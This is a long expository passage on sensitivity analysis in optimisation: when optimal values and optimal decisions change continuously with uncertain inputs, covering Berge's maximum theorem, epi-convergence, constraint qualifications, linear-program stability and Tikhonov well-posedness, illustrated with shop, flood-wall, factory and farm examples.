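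The explanation applies even to a particle moving in a straight line with constant acceleration. Two such particles that start from the same place with the same acceleration, but with speeds that differ by 0.001 metres per second, are 10 centimetres apart after 100 seconds and a kilometre apart after a million seconds, or about twelve days. Over any fixed period, a small enough difference in speed keeps the gap below 10 centimetres, so the path depends continuously on the start when paths are compared over a finite time. But no difference in speed, however small, keeps the gap below 10 centimetres for ever, so continuity fails when paths are compared over all time.

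Hadamard's continuity condition concerned finite periods, whereas Duhem's question covered all time. One could restore continuity for all time by calling two starting states close only if their paths stay close forever, but nobody can observe whether they do. Fletcher thinks that both men would have preferred the finite comparison for this reason. In a decision problem the period is usually known, so the operator of a satellite with a ten-year life, for example, should compare paths over ten years.

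### Decisions that can only jump

If the shop can order any quantity, an error of one unit in the lower demand size moves its best order by one unit. If the supplier sells only pallets of 50, the same error can move the best order by a whole pallet. At p = 0.49 the best order is still 100. But if low demand is really 101, an order of 100 costs 49.51 on average and an order of 150 costs 49.49, so the best order becomes 150, although the saving is only 0.02.

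A yes-or-no decision can't change gradually. If building a bridge is best at some traffic forecasts and not building it is best at others, the optimal decision has to switch somewhere in between, however good the model. Since the decision can't be continuous at every input, it makes more sense to measure the distance from the assumed input to the nearest switch, which is called the stability radius.

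For a choice between two options, *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) gives the stability radius as the difference between their costs, which is 10,000 for the two bids of 10.00 and 10.01 million. This is correct if the size of a change is measured by the sum of the errors in the two bids. If it is measured by the larger error, the radius is only 5,000, because an error of 5,000 in each bid, in opposite directions, closes the gap.

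The two measures can differ far more in larger problems. Friedlander (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem*, studies how to match two groups of n objects, such as workers and jobs, at the lowest total cost. Suppose there are 100 workers and the best assignment beats the next best by 200. It stays optimal as long as the errors in all 10,000 individual costs add up to no more than 200. If every cost could be wrong by up to r, the largest safe r is the smallest value, over all rival assignments, of

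(extra cost of the rival) / (2 × number of workers who would change jobs).

By Friedlander's bounds, this is between 1 and 50. An analyst who reports a margin of 200 to a manager worried about errors in every cost would overstate the margin at least fourfold.

No single positive radius holds for all costs, because two assignments can be almost tied. Friedlander therefore asks what radius to expect when the recorded costs contain random errors with standard deviation σ. In the worst case, all assignments have the same true cost, and the average radius is about σ/(n√(2 ln n)) when n is large. For 100 workers, that is roughly 1/300 of the errors' standard deviation. But in this case the manager loses nothing by choosing the wrong assignment, so a tiny radius does not show that a mistake would be expensive.

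Jumps also make decisions hard to carry out. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no continuous physical process can make a discrete decision from a continuous input within a bounded time. In the classic example, an ass stands between two bales of hay, and its position an hour later depends continuously on where it starts. From some starting points it reaches the left bale and from others the right, so from some points in between it must have reached neither. Lamport notes that such indecision arises where either choice would be acceptable, and that one can sometimes avoid it by allowing intermediate choices. The shop can do this near p = 0.5 by ordering 150 at almost no extra cost, but a driver at a railway crossing can't safely stop halfway, even when waiting and crossing would both be safe.

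### Making an honest choice

The modeller should choose perturbations that reflect how the model could be wrong, and should do so before seeing the results. Fletcher advises considering all and only the models that represent situations one regards as possible, and judging their similarity by the properties that matter in the case at hand. The evidence for each input's range should come from outside the model, for example from past forecasting errors, instrument precision or disagreement among experts.

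In *Sensitivity Analyses Would Help*, the economist Edward Leamer (1985) calls a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful. With 100 weeks of records, a credible range for the shop's p is 0.39 to 0.59, which is two standard errors either side of the estimate. The best order could then be 100 or 200, which is no use to the warehouse, but the optimal expected cost lies between 39 and 50, which may be narrow enough for a budget.

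A modeller can easily design a test that the model will pass. The definition of a Rockafellian allows f(u, x) = φ(x) for every u, in which case changing u has no effect. The shop could rig the test less obviously by varying only its storage limit, or by varying p by 0.005 when its records leave an error of 0.05. A switch to a finer distance after a failed test is also suspect if the modeller has learned nothing new about the likely errors.

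A standard measure can overstate how robust a result is. Economists often report how strong the influence of omitted variables would have to be to reduce an estimated effect to zero. Masten and Poirier (2022) show that a widely used measure of this kind can be large even when a much weaker influence would reverse the sign of the effect, because the estimate can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.

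Modellers can avoid some of these problems by working backwards from the recommendation. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, a guide to appraising public spending, defines a "switching value" as the value a key input would need to take for the recommendation to change (2018 definition, quoted in Designing Buildings' *Switching value*). The shop's switching values are 0.50 for the probability of high demand and 1.041 for the shortage cost. Anyone who knows the business can judge whether errors large enough to reach these values are likely, without relying on a range chosen by the modeller.

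## Testing whether the optimal value changes continuously

Once a modeller has chosen which inputs to vary, the optimal value is usually the easiest output to test for continuity. The tests require knowing only how the loss and the feasible set change with the inputs.

### When a best decision exists

Before testing how the optimal value changes, one should check that some decision attains it. Weierstrass's theorem guarantees this when the loss is lower semicontinuous and the set of allowed decisions is nonempty and compact. A set is compact if every sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. When a decision consists of finitely many numbers, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones.

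To prove the theorem, we choose feasible decisions x₁, x₂, … whose losses approach the optimal value. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a feasible decision x̄. By lower semicontinuity, the loss at x̄ is no higher than the limit of the losses along that subsequence. That limit is the optimal value, so x̄ attains it.

Whether a best decision exists can depend on a small detail. In the flood-wall problem, the damage of 1,000 occurred only if the water rose above the wall. Suppose instead that it also occurs when the water just reaches the top. Against 300 centimetres of water, walls of 301, 300.1 and 300.01 centimetres are all safe, but a wall of exactly 300 leads to a loss of 1,300. The loss is no longer lower semicontinuous, and no wall is best, because any safe wall could be slightly lower and still be safe. The optimal value is still 300, because it is the greatest lower bound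 of the losses, and it still changes continuously with the water level. This failure therefore doesn't matter to a town that would accept a near-optimal wall.

### Berge's maximum theorem

The standard test for continuity comes from the French mathematician Claude Berge. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 10. Berge's maximum theorem*, traces it to a work of 1959. Berge's version concerns maximisation. For minimisation, it requires that

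- the loss f(x, θ) is continuous in x and θ together;
- the feasible set C(θ) is nonempty and compact for every θ;
- C is both upper and lower hemicontinuous.

The optimal value v is then continuous. The theorem also guarantees that the set of optimisers is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous, which matters for testing whether the optimal decision changes continuously.

*Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria* (Wilkins, 2024) shows that hemicontinuity can be described with sequences. This description makes the proof short. Let the inputs θₙ approach θ. Lower hemicontinuity means that for every x in C(θ) there are decisions xₙ in C(θₙ) that converge to x. Upper hemicontinuity, together with compactness, means that any sequence of decisions xₙ in C(θₙ) has a subsequence that converges to a member of C(θ).

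**The value cannot jump up.** Let x* be an optimal decision at θ, which exists by Weierstrass's theorem. Because C is lower hemicontinuous, there are decisions xₙ in C(θₙ) that converge to x*. Each xₙ is feasible at θₙ, so v(θₙ) ≤ f(xₙ, θₙ). The loss is continuous, so f(xₙ, θₙ) converges to f(x*, θ) = v(θ). Therefore lim sup v(θₙ) ≤ v(θ).

**The value cannot jump down.** Suppose v(θₙ) were below v(θ) by at least some fixed positive amount for infinitely many n. For each of these n, let xₙ be optimal at θₙ. By upper hemicontinuity and compactness, some subsequence of the xₙ converges to a decision x̄ in C(θ). Since the loss is continuous, f(x̄, θ) is also below v(θ) by at least that amount. This is a contradiction, because x̄ is feasible at θ and v(θ) is the lowest feasible loss there.

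Each half of the proof uses only some of the hypotheses, and Feinberg, Kasyanov and Kraemer (2021) state the halves separately in *Continuity of Parametric Optima for Possibly Discontinuous Functions and Noncompact Decision Sets*. Lower hemicontinuity and an upper semicontinuous loss rule out upward jumps in the value. Upper hemicontinuity, compactness and a lower semicontinuous loss rule out downward jumps. The separation is useful when only one direction matters. For example, a department that has set aside v(θ) worries about upward jumps, so it needs to check only the first pair of hypotheses.

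The shop's problem meets the theorem's conditions. The shop can order any amount from 0 to the storage limit of 250, so the feasible set is compact and doesn't change with the probability p. The expected cost is continuous in the order and p together. The optimal cost is therefore continuous in p, even at p = 0.5, where the best order jumps. The theorem also covers a shop that can order only pallets of 50, because its feasible set is finite and therefore compact.

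When the feasible set varies with the input, *Stability analysis of the value function and its maximizers set* (Cotrina, Fierro and López, 2024) gives an equivalent form of upper hemicontinuity that is easier to check. Limits of feasible decisions must be feasible for the limiting input, and one bounded set must contain the feasible decisions for all nearby inputs. The first requirement always holds for constraints of the form g(x, θ) ≤ 0 with g continuous, so in most models the remaining steps are to find a common bound and check lower hemicontinuity.

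### Dropping the hypotheses one at a time

Suppose we choose x between 0 and 1 to minimise the loss x, subject to θ(x − 1) = 0. At θ = 0 every x satisfies the constraint, so the best decision is 0 and the optimal value is 0. At any other θ, however close to 0, only x = 1 satisfies it, so the optimal value is 1. The value jumps even though the loss is continuous and the feasible sets are compact and upper hemicontinuous in θ. Lower hemicontinuity fails at θ = 0, because the decision 0 is feasible there but no decision near it is feasible at any other θ. A modeller could cause this jump by rounding a tiny coefficient to zero.

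The optimal value can drop if the feasible set suddenly grows. In an example simplified from Feinberg and colleagues, the only permitted decision is x = 1 when θ is at most 1/2, but any x from 0 to 1 is permitted when θ is higher. If the loss is x, the optimal value falls from 1 to 0 as θ passes 1/2. Upper hemicontinuity is the only hypothesis that fails at θ = 1/2.

The optimal value can jump even when the feasible set is fixed, if that set is not compact. Let θ ≥ 0 be the profit per unit of an investment and x ≥ 0 the number of units bought, and suppose total profit is capped at 1. The loss to minimise is −min(θx, 1). If θ = 0, no investment earns anything and the optimal value is 0. If θ > 0, buying 1/θ units earns the full profit and the optimal value is −1. The optimal value jumps at θ = 0 because the number of units needed to earn the full profit grows without limit as θ approaches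 0.

Limiting the investment to 1,000 units makes the value continuous, since it becomes −min(1000θ, 1). But the value still falls from 0 to −1 as θ rises from 0 to 0.001, which is hardly better than a jump for an investor who knows θ only to within 0.001.

The optimal value can also jump because the loss jumps, as the firm's fee does at a population threshold. But Berge's hypotheses, which include a continuous loss, are sufficient for the optimal value to be continuous, not necessary. The flood-wall problem also has a discontinuous loss, yet its optimal value is continuous because the town can respond to slightly higher water with a slightly higher wall.

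The same is true of the conditions on the feasible set. In another example from Feinberg and colleagues, the loss is 1 − θx. The only permitted decision at θ = 0 is x = 1, but any x from 0 to 1 is permitted at other values of θ between 0 and 1. The feasible set suddenly grows as θ leaves 0, but none of the new decisions is better than x = 1, so the best decision stays the same and the value, 1 − θ, is continuous. A failed condition is therefore a reason to examine the value more closely, but it does not prove that the value jumps.

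### Losses that jump and decisions without limit

Feinberg and colleagues weaken Berge's hypotheses to cover many of these cases. To exclude upward jumps in the optimal value, they use a condition introduced by Tian and Zhou. It requires that, for any decision x feasible at the assumed input and any positive margin, every input close enough to the assumed one has a feasible decision whose loss exceeds that of x by no more than that margin. This decision need not be close to x. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so the value jumps up whenever it fails.

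The flood wall meets the condition. If the water rises from 300 to 300.1 centimetres, the old wall's loss jumps to 1,300, but a wall of 300.1 centimetres loses only 0.1 more than the old wall lost before the rise. The firm with the fee does not meet the condition, because every decision costs 30 more above the threshold.

Feinberg and colleagues apply their results to stock control with a fixed charge for each delivery. The charge makes the loss discontinuous, since ordering even one unit incurs it and ordering nothing does not. Suppose the shop already has s units, with s at most 100, pays 10 for a delivery of any size, and believes that p = 0.49. To keep the sums simple, ignore the price of the goods. With no delivery, the expected cost is 149 − s. Ordering enough to bring the stock up to 100 costs 10 + 49 = 59. The shop should therefore order if s is below 90, and its optimal cost is

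min(149 − s, 59).

With 89 units in stock, the shop should order 11 more, at an optimal cost of 59. With 91, it should order nothing, and the optimal cost is 58. At 90, ordering and not ordering both cost 59. The optimal cost is continuous because the shop can keep ordering nothing as its stock changes, or adjust a positive order by a unit or two without paying a second charge.

When decisions are unbounded, *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld, 2013) replaces compactness of the feasible set with two conditions. First, the loss must be lower semicontinuous. Second, if inputs θₙ approach θ and feasible decisions xₙ have losses below some common bound, then some subsequence of the xₙ must converge to a decision that is feasible at θ. The loss must therefore grow without bound as feasible decisions go to infinity.

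The chemical process with loss (x − θ)² satisfies this even if the model allows any temperature, because extreme temperatures lead to huge losses. The investment with capped profit does not, because its loss never exceeds 0 no matter how many units one buys.

Checking this at each input separately is not enough. In an example that Feinberg and colleagues take from Luque-Vásquez and Hernández-Lerma, a decision x can be any number from 0 upwards. For θ ≤ 0 the loss is 1 + x, so the best decision is 0 and the value is 1. For θ > 0 the loss is 1 + x until halfway to x = 1/θ, then falls to 0 at 1/θ and rises without limit after that. Very large decisions therefore have very large losses at each fixed θ. But the best decision is 100 when θ = 0.01 and 10,000 when θ = 0.0001, so no single bound contains the best decisions for all small positive θ, and the value jumps from 1 to 0 as θ becomes positive.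 A solver that searched only decisions up to 1,000 would report a value of 1 at θ = 0.0001, where the true value is 0.

These continuity theorems apply only to inputs for which the problem has a feasible decision. The modeller has to check separately whether a small error in the inputs could leave the problem with no feasible decision.

### Epi-convergence

A method that treats the loss and the constraints together avoids this gap. As before, let φ(x) be the loss under the assumed input, with φ(x) = ∞ if x breaks a constraint. Let φₙ be the corresponding functions for inputs that approach the assumed one. The functions φₙ epi-converge to φ if they pass a two-part test at every decision x, which Royset states as follows:

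- for every sequence xₙ that converges to x, lim inf φₙ(xₙ) ≥ φ(x);
- for at least one sequence xₙ that converges to x, lim sup φₙ(xₙ) ≤ φ(x).

Here lim inf and lim sup are the lowest and highest values that the losses repeatedly reach or approach as n grows. The first part rules out low losses that occur under slightly different inputs but disappear in the limit. The second ensures that every decision has another nearby that is about as good under the perturbed input.

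Epi-convergence is named after the epigraph of a function, the set of points on or above its graph. The functions φₙ epi-converge to φ when the distance from any fixed point to the epigraph of φₙ converges to the distance from that point to the epigraph of φ.

Suppose that the φₙ epi-converge to φ, that φ is finite for at least one decision and never −∞, and that one compact set contains an optimiser of each perturbed problem. Then the optimal values converge to the optimal value under the assumed input, and any limit of optimisers is optimal. The losses need not be smooth or convex. The theorem also covers solvers that stop early, because limits of near-optimal decisions are optimal if the tolerance shrinks to zero.

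Royset applies the test to a decision-maker who minimises the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. People rarely know exactly how cautious they want to be, so the percentage is an uncertain input. The optimal value changes continuously as the percentage varies strictly between 0 and 100, if there are finitely many scenarios, the set of decisions is compact, and the costs vary continuously with the decision.

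One might expect a simpler test to work, namely whether the loss of each fixed decision converges. It doesn't, because the best decision can move. For decisions between 0 and 1, let

φₙ(x) = min(1, |2nx − 2|).

This loss is 1 except for a narrow dip between 1/(2n) and 3/(2n), which reaches 0 at x = 1/n. As n grows, the dip moves past any fixed x, so the loss of every decision converges to 1. The optimal value of every φₙ is 0, but that of the limit is 1. The first part of the test fails at x = 0, since the decisions 1/n approach 0 and their losses are all 0. An analyst who compared the losses at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on would miss the dip at n = 1,000, where it lies between 0.0005 and 0.0015.

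Loss functions can epi-converge even when the loss from a fixed decision does not converge to its value at the limit. As the water level falls towards 300 centimetres, the loss from a wall of exactly 300 centimetres stays near 1,300, then drops to 300 when the water reaches that level. The functions still epi-converge, because walls exactly as high as the water have losses approaching 300. The optimal value is therefore continuous.

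A much quicker test works when the constraints are exact and only the loss is uncertain. If an error in the inputs changes the loss of every feasible decision by at most δ, it changes the optimal value by at most δ. In the shop's problem, δ is 1 for an error of 0.01 in p. Unlike epi-convergence, this test also gives a bound on the size of the change.

### Constraints that leave no room

Most jumps in practice probably come from constraints. Suppose a firm has a budget of exactly £1 million, which is the price of the machine it wants. Its loss is 20 with the machine and 50 without it. If the budget is £1 smaller, the optimal value jumps from 20 to 50. Lower hemicontinuity fails because the firm cannot buy slightly less than a whole machine.

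When decisions can vary gradually, the usual way to prevent jumps in the optimal value is to require some slack in the constraints. Suppose the constraints are gⱼ(x) ≤ 0, where each gⱼ is continuous and also convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. Slater's condition then requires a single decision x̂ with gⱼ(x̂) < 0 for every j.

One such decision is enough to make the feasible set lower hemicontinuous. If we move any feasible x a small fraction t of the way towards x̂, convexity ensures that every constraint holds strictly, so the new decision stays feasible after a small enough change in the inputs. Since t can be as small as we like, there are feasible decisions near x for all nearby inputs, as lower hemicontinuity requires.

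The same argument limits how far the value can rise. Suppose the loss is convex too, x̂ has slack of at least s in every constraint, and an error tightens each constraint by δ, where δ is at most s. Moving a fraction δ/s of the way from the optimiser to x̂ restores feasibility. The optimal value therefore rises by at most

(δ/s) × (loss at x̂ − original optimal value).

A large slack at a nearly optimal decision gives a strong guarantee. If the slack s is tiny, Slater's condition still holds but guarantees little.

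Without convexity, the optimal value can jump even if some decision satisfies the constraint strictly. Suppose the loss is x and the constraint is x²(x − 2)(x − 3) + u ≤ 0. At u = 0, the feasible decisions are 0 and everything from 2 to 3. The decision 2.5 satisfies the constraint strictly, but the best decision is 0, with a value of 0. At u = 0.01, the decision 0 is no longer feasible and the optimal value jumps to about 2.

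The slack has to be available near an optimiser. If the constraints are differentiable, the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition ensures this. It requires a direction d in which every constraint that holds with equality at x becomes slack at a positive rate:

∇gⱼ(x) · d < 0 for every j with gⱼ(x) = 0.

Here ∇gⱼ(x) is the gradient of constraint j, which lists the constraint's slope with respect to each component of the decision. If the problem also has equality constraints, their gradients must be linearly independent, and moving in the direction d must keep the equations satisfied to first order. In the example above, the constraint's slope at x = 0 is zero, so no direction d satisfies the condition.

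If the condition holds at one optimiser, the value cannot jump up. It cannot jump down either if a single compact set contains the feasible decisions for all nearby inputs. Mou (2024) summarises results showing that, under these two assumptions, a small change in the input changes the value by at most a proportional amount, which is stronger than continuity. Equations need particular care because they never hold with slack. Two equations that repeat the same requirement are harmless when exact, but a tiny error in one can make them contradict each other.

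### Royset's constraint, worked through

The problem from *Good and Bad Optimization Models* that appeared earlier, minimising x² + 1 subject to (x − 2)(x − 4) + u ≤ 0, shows how these tests work together. Since (x − 2)(x − 4) = (x − 3)² − 1, the constraint is the same as

(x − 3)² ≤ 1 − u.

For u ≤ 1, the feasible decisions run from 3 − √(1 − u) to 3 + √(1 − u). The loss increases with x when x is positive, so for u between −8 and 1 the best decision is the lower end of this range. Substituting it into the loss gives

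v(u) = 11 − u − 6√(1 − u).

If u exceeds 1, no decision is feasible and the value is infinite.

| u | Feasible decisions | Best decision | Optimal value | Rate at which the value rises with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.684 to 3.316 | 2.684 | 8.20 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 to 3.1 | 2.9 | 9.41 | 29 |
| 1 | 3 only | 3 | 10 | Unbounded as u approaches 1 |

As u approaches 1 from below, the optimal value approaches 10, and the problem passes both parts of the epi-convergence test. As u approaches 1 from above, the problem fails the second part. At u = 1.01, for example, every decision has an infinite loss, so none can replace x = 3. Both conditions on the constraint also fail at u = 1. The minimum of (x − 2)(x − 4) + 1 is 0, so no decision satisfies the constraint with slack. The constraint's slope at x = 3 is 2 × 3 − 6 = 0, so moving in either direction creates no slack to first order.

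If the modeller knows that errors can only loosen the constraint, the optimal value is continuous for all the errors that can occur. If an error could tighten the constraint, the model is unusable at u = 1 as written. Royset recommends replacing such a constraint with a penalty, which is one of several possible repairs.

Economists call the rate in the last column of the table the shadow price of the constraint, and most solvers report it along with the solution. It rises from 8.5 to 29 between u = 0.9 and u = 0.99 and grows without limit after that. A very high shadow price suggests that the constraint is close to leaving no feasible decision, although it may just reflect the units of measurement.

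At u = 0.9 the problem is stable, and we can bound how much its optimal value changes. The decision x = 3 has slack of 0.1 and a loss of 10. By the bound for convex problems, tightening the constraint by 0.05 raises the value by at most half the difference between 10 and 8.20, or 0.90. The true increase is 0.51. If the constraint could tighten by more than 0.1, however, the problem may have no solution, and continuity at u = 0.9 does not rule this out.

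### Linear programs

In a linear program, the loss and the constraints are linear in the decision. Firms use linear programs to plan production, transport and blending, often with thousands of constraints. In *On the Continuity of the Value of a Linear Program*, Wets (1982) writes the problem as minimising cx subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0. In a diet problem, x is the amount of each food, c the food prices, b the required amount of each nutrient, and A the amount of each nutrient in a unit of each food.

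If A is exact and only b and c may be wrong, the optimal value is continuous wherever it is finite, and it is piecewise linear in b when c is fixed and in c when b is fixed. An error in A can make the value jump. In an example based on one of Wets's, the loss is x, with x ≥ 0 and the constraint θx ≥ θ. For every positive θ the constraint requires x ≥ 1, so the optimal value is 1. At θ = 0 every x ≥ 0 satisfies the constraint, so the optimal value is 0.

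Even with A exact, the optimal value is continuous only among problems where it is finite, and a small change in the data can take a problem out of that set. Suppose a factory must make 100 units a day on two machines. One can make up to 60 units at a cost of 1 each, and the other up to 40 at a cost of 2 each. The only feasible plan is to run both at full capacity, at a cost of 140. If demand rises to 100.1, no plan is feasible, so the original problem lies on the edge of the set of problems that have a solution.

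*A Characterization of Stability in Linear Programming* (Robinson, 1977) gives an exact test for changes in all the data, including A. The test uses the dual problem, a second linear program whose solutions are shadow prices for the constraints. When a linear program has a solution, the set of optimal decisions and the set of optimal shadow prices are stable under all small changes in the data if and only if both sets are bounded. If they are, the distance from any solution of the changed problem to the set of original solutions is at most a constant times the size of the change.

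The factory's optimal plan is unique, so the set of optimal decisions is certainly bounded. The shadow prices are not. Let y be the price of a unit of demand, with y at least 2, and let the capacity prices of the two machines be y − 1 and y − 2. The total value of these prices is

100y − 60(y − 1) − 40(y − 2) = 140

whatever y is, so every such y is optimal. A solver that reports one of these prices, say 2, gives no hint of the problem. If the second machine could make 50 units, the plan and its cost would be the same, but the only optimal price of demand would be 2, and one more unit of demand would indeed cost 2.

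We can test for stability without computing the whole set of shadow prices. Wets notes that Robinson's condition holds exactly when the program still has a feasible decision after every small enough change in b and the dual still has feasible prices after every small enough change in c. For a program in Wets's form, we can check both by solving it two more times, once with every entry of b raised slightly and once with every entry of c lowered slightly. If both runs give a finite value, the program is stable. In the factory's problem, raising every entry of b by 1 means meeting a demand of 101 with capacities of 59 and 39, which is impossible. If the original capacities were 60 and 50, the same change would leave 59 and 49, which suffice.

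A diet problem passes the test if every food has a positive price and contains some of every nutrient. Buying more food can then meet higher requirements, and the cost cannot fall without limit because slightly lower prices are still positive.

Unstable programs are rare among linear programs with arbitrary coefficients. Goberna and Todorov show that for almost all linear programs, sufficiently small changes in the data do not affect whether the program and its dual are feasible and have finite values. But real programs often have exact relationships built into them, such as capacity that equals demand or flows into a warehouse that must equal flows out, so they may be among the exceptions. Robinson's test may be stricter than a modeller needs, because it allows every coefficient to change. The 1 in "units in minus units out", for example, isn't an estimate, so it doesn't matter whether the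 model would still work if it were 1.001. If a program fails the test only because of such changes, the modeller can keep those coefficients fixed and test the others.

### A checklist for the optimal value

1. **Feasibility.** Tighten the constraints by the largest plausible error and solve again. If no decision is feasible, the value becomes infinite within the range of likely errors.
2. **Bounds.** Find one compact set that contains a best decision for every nearby input. If none exists, the value may drop suddenly.
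3. **Loss.** Look for thresholds, fixed charges and penalties that switch on abruptly. If there are any, check whether a slightly different decision avoids the jump.
4. **Slack.** In a convex problem, find a decision that satisfies all the inequalities strictly. Otherwise, check the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition at an optimiser. For whole-number decisions, check that an optimal choice doesn't use up a limit exactly.
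5. **Linear programs.** Solve again with b slightly higher, and again with c slightly lower.
6. **Size.** Compute the value at both ends of each input's plausible range and at several points between, including combinations of errors. Do this even if the model passes every other test, because a continuous value can still change a great deal.

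## Testing whether the optimal decision changes continuously

The optimal decision can jump even where the optimal value is continuous, as the shop's does at p = 0.5. A modeller who relies on the decision therefore needs a further test. Under the hypotheses of Berge's theorem, the set of optimisers S(θ) is upper hemicontinuous. If S(θ) contains only one decision at the assumed input, the optimal decision is continuous there.

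To see why, let x* be the only optimiser at θ, and choose any distance r > 0. The decisions less than r from x* form an open set that contains S(θ). By upper hemicontinuity, this set also contains S(θ′) when θ′ is close enough to θ, so every optimiser of the perturbed problem is less than r from x*. If the perturbed problem has several optimisers, this bound holds for whichever one the software returns.

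If two decisions a and b tie at θ, the same argument shows only that each perturbed optimiser is near a or near b. A small error that raises the loss of a relative to b makes b the best decision, and the opposite error makes a the best. Ferger (2025), in *Epi-convergence in distribution of normal integrands*, proves a similar result for random losses, such as those estimated from data. Single solutions converge to the limit problem's optimiser if it is unique, and otherwise only to the set of optimisers.

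A strictly convex loss has at most one optimiser in a convex feasible set. A loss is strictly convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph lies above the graph except at its ends. If there were two optimisers, the decision halfway between them would be feasible and have a lower loss, so neither would be optimal.

### A linear program whose best corner switches

Linear losses are not strictly convex, so ties can occur. Suppose a farm has 100 hectares of land and 150 days of labour. A hectare of barley takes 1 day and earns £500, and a hectare of wheat takes 2 days and earns w pounds. If the farm plants x hectares of wheat and y of barley, it wants to minimise −(wx + 500y) subject to

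x + y ≤ 100, 2x + y ≤ 150, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

A linear program with a bounded feasible set has an optimiser at a corner of that set. The farm's feasible set has three corners to compare, besides the one where nothing is planted.

| Wheat (ha) | Barley (ha) | Profit (£) | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50,000 | At most 500 |
| 50 | 50 | 50w + 25,000 | From 500 to 1,000 |
| 75 | 0 | 75w | At least 1,000 |

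At w = 495 the farm should plant only barley, and at w = 505 it should plant half its land with wheat, but the best profit rises by only £250. At w = 500, any area of wheat from 0 to 50 hectares is optimal if the farm plants the rest of its land with barley.

An error in w either leaves the plan unchanged or makes it jump. Most solvers can report the range of prices over which the plan stays the same, here £500 to £1,000. An error in a limit instead moves the corner. With 101 hectares of land and w = 700, the best plan becomes 49 hectares of wheat and 52 of barley.

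Solvers usually return a single corner, so their output doesn't show whether there is a tie. To check for a tie, the modeller can add a constraint that keeps profit within some tolerance of its maximum, then find the smallest and largest wheat areas that satisfy it. At w = 505 with a tolerance of £250, the wheat area can be anything from 0 to 50.5 hectares, so the model gives almost no reason to prefer 50.

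### How Tikhonov's condition relates to Hadamard's

Although Tikhonov's condition concerns a single loss, it also limits how far the optimiser can move when the loss changes. Let f be the assumed loss, with optimiser x*, and let g be a loss that differs from f by at most ε at every feasible decision. If x′ is optimal for g, then

f(x′) ≤ g(x′) + ε ≤ g(x*) + ε ≤ f(x*) + 2ε.

The optimiser of the perturbed problem is therefore optimal for the original one to within 2ε. If f is Tikhonov well-posed, such decisions converge to x* as ε goes to zero, so the optimal decision is stable under every small change in the loss.

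The converse uses a construction from *Metrically Well-Set Minimization Problems* (Bednarczuk and Penot, 1992). It replaces the loss f(x) with the larger of f(x) and v + ε, where v is the optimal value. This changes the loss by at most ε, but makes every decision whose original loss is within ε of v exactly optimal. So if optimisers of nearby problems must be close to x*, near-optimal decisions for the original problem must be too.

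Revalski (1987), in *Generic Well-Posedness in Some Classes of Optimization Problems*, lets the feasible set vary too. A Hadamard well-posed problem is then always Tikhonov well-posed. The converse holds if the loss is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any tolerance there is a step size below which no move, from any starting point, changes the loss by more than that tolerance.

When decisions are unbounded, a continuous loss is not enough to ensure that the optimal decision changes continuously. Suppose a decision is a pair (x, y), the constraint is y = 0, and the loss is the larger of x² − x⁴|y| and −1. On the line y = 0 the loss is x², so the problem is Tikhonov well-posed and the best x is 0. If the constraint is really y = 0.0001, the lowest loss is −1, and x must be at least 100 from zero to attain it. The smaller the error in the constraint, the further from zero x must be. If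 each decision consists of finitely many numbers and the decisions form a closed and bounded region, every continuous loss is uniformly continuous and this cannot happen.

### What convexity adds

For convex problems, checking that the minimiser is unique is often enough. Ioffe and Lucchetti (2005) note in *Generic Well-Posedness in Minimization Problems* that a convex, lower semicontinuous loss with a unique minimiser is Tikhonov well-posed if decisions consist of finitely many numbers.

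Suppose instead that some near-optimal decisions stayed at least a distance r from x*, however small the tolerance. By convexity, the decision at distance r on the line segment from x* to each of them would also be near-optimal. The decisions at distance r form a compact set, so as the tolerance shrinks to zero, a subsequence of these near-optimal decisions would converge to a decision in that set. This limit would be optimal by lower semicontinuity, which contradicts the uniqueness of x*.

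The argument fails if a decision has infinitely many components, because the decisions at distance r no longer form a compact set. Let the loss be

x₁² + x₂²/2 + x₃²/3 + …

The only optimiser sets every component to zero. But setting the kth component to 1 and the rest to zero gives an objective value of only 1/k, although that decision is always at distance 1 from the optimiser. A modeller who approximates a continuous heating schedule with thousands of short intervals may meet a finite version of this problem. The best schedule may be unique, yet some large changes to it may barely worsen the objective.

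In *Convex optimization and the epi-distance topology*, Beer and Lucchetti (1991) show that Tikhonov well-posedness is the weakest condition that ensures approximate minimisers of nearby convex losses converge to the true minimiser. They call two losses close when, within any bounded region, each point is almost equally far from the two epigraphs. *The EPI-Distance Topology* (1992) shows that, under standard conditions on the constraints, small changes in a convex loss and its feasible set cause only small changes in the loss restricted to that set. The convergence result therefore also covers simultaneous errors in the loss and the constraints.

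Losses that are not convex need an additional bound. *AW-Convergence and Well-Posedness of Non Convex Functions* (2003) obtains the same convergence if the decisions with low losses in all the nearby problems lie in a common bounded set. Without this bound, an error could create a better decision arbitrarily far away.

### When several decisions are optimal

Bednarczuk and Penot do not require the optimiser to be unique. They call a problem metrically well-set if the distance from every minimising sequence to the set of optimisers goes to zero. For uniformly continuous losses, they prove that this is equivalent to a form of upper hemicontinuity of the set of optimisers under small changes in the loss and the feasible set. Each optimiser of a slightly perturbed problem is then close to some optimiser of the original problem, though not necessarily to the one the modeller chose.

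Unlike Furi and Vignoli's relaxed definition, this one allows an unbounded set of optimisers. In one of Bednarczuk and Penot's examples, the loss is x₁, where x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is at least 0, so every decision with x₁ = 0 is optimal. The decisions (1/n, n) are a minimising sequence with no convergent subsequence, but their distance from the set of optimisers is 1/n, which tends to 0.

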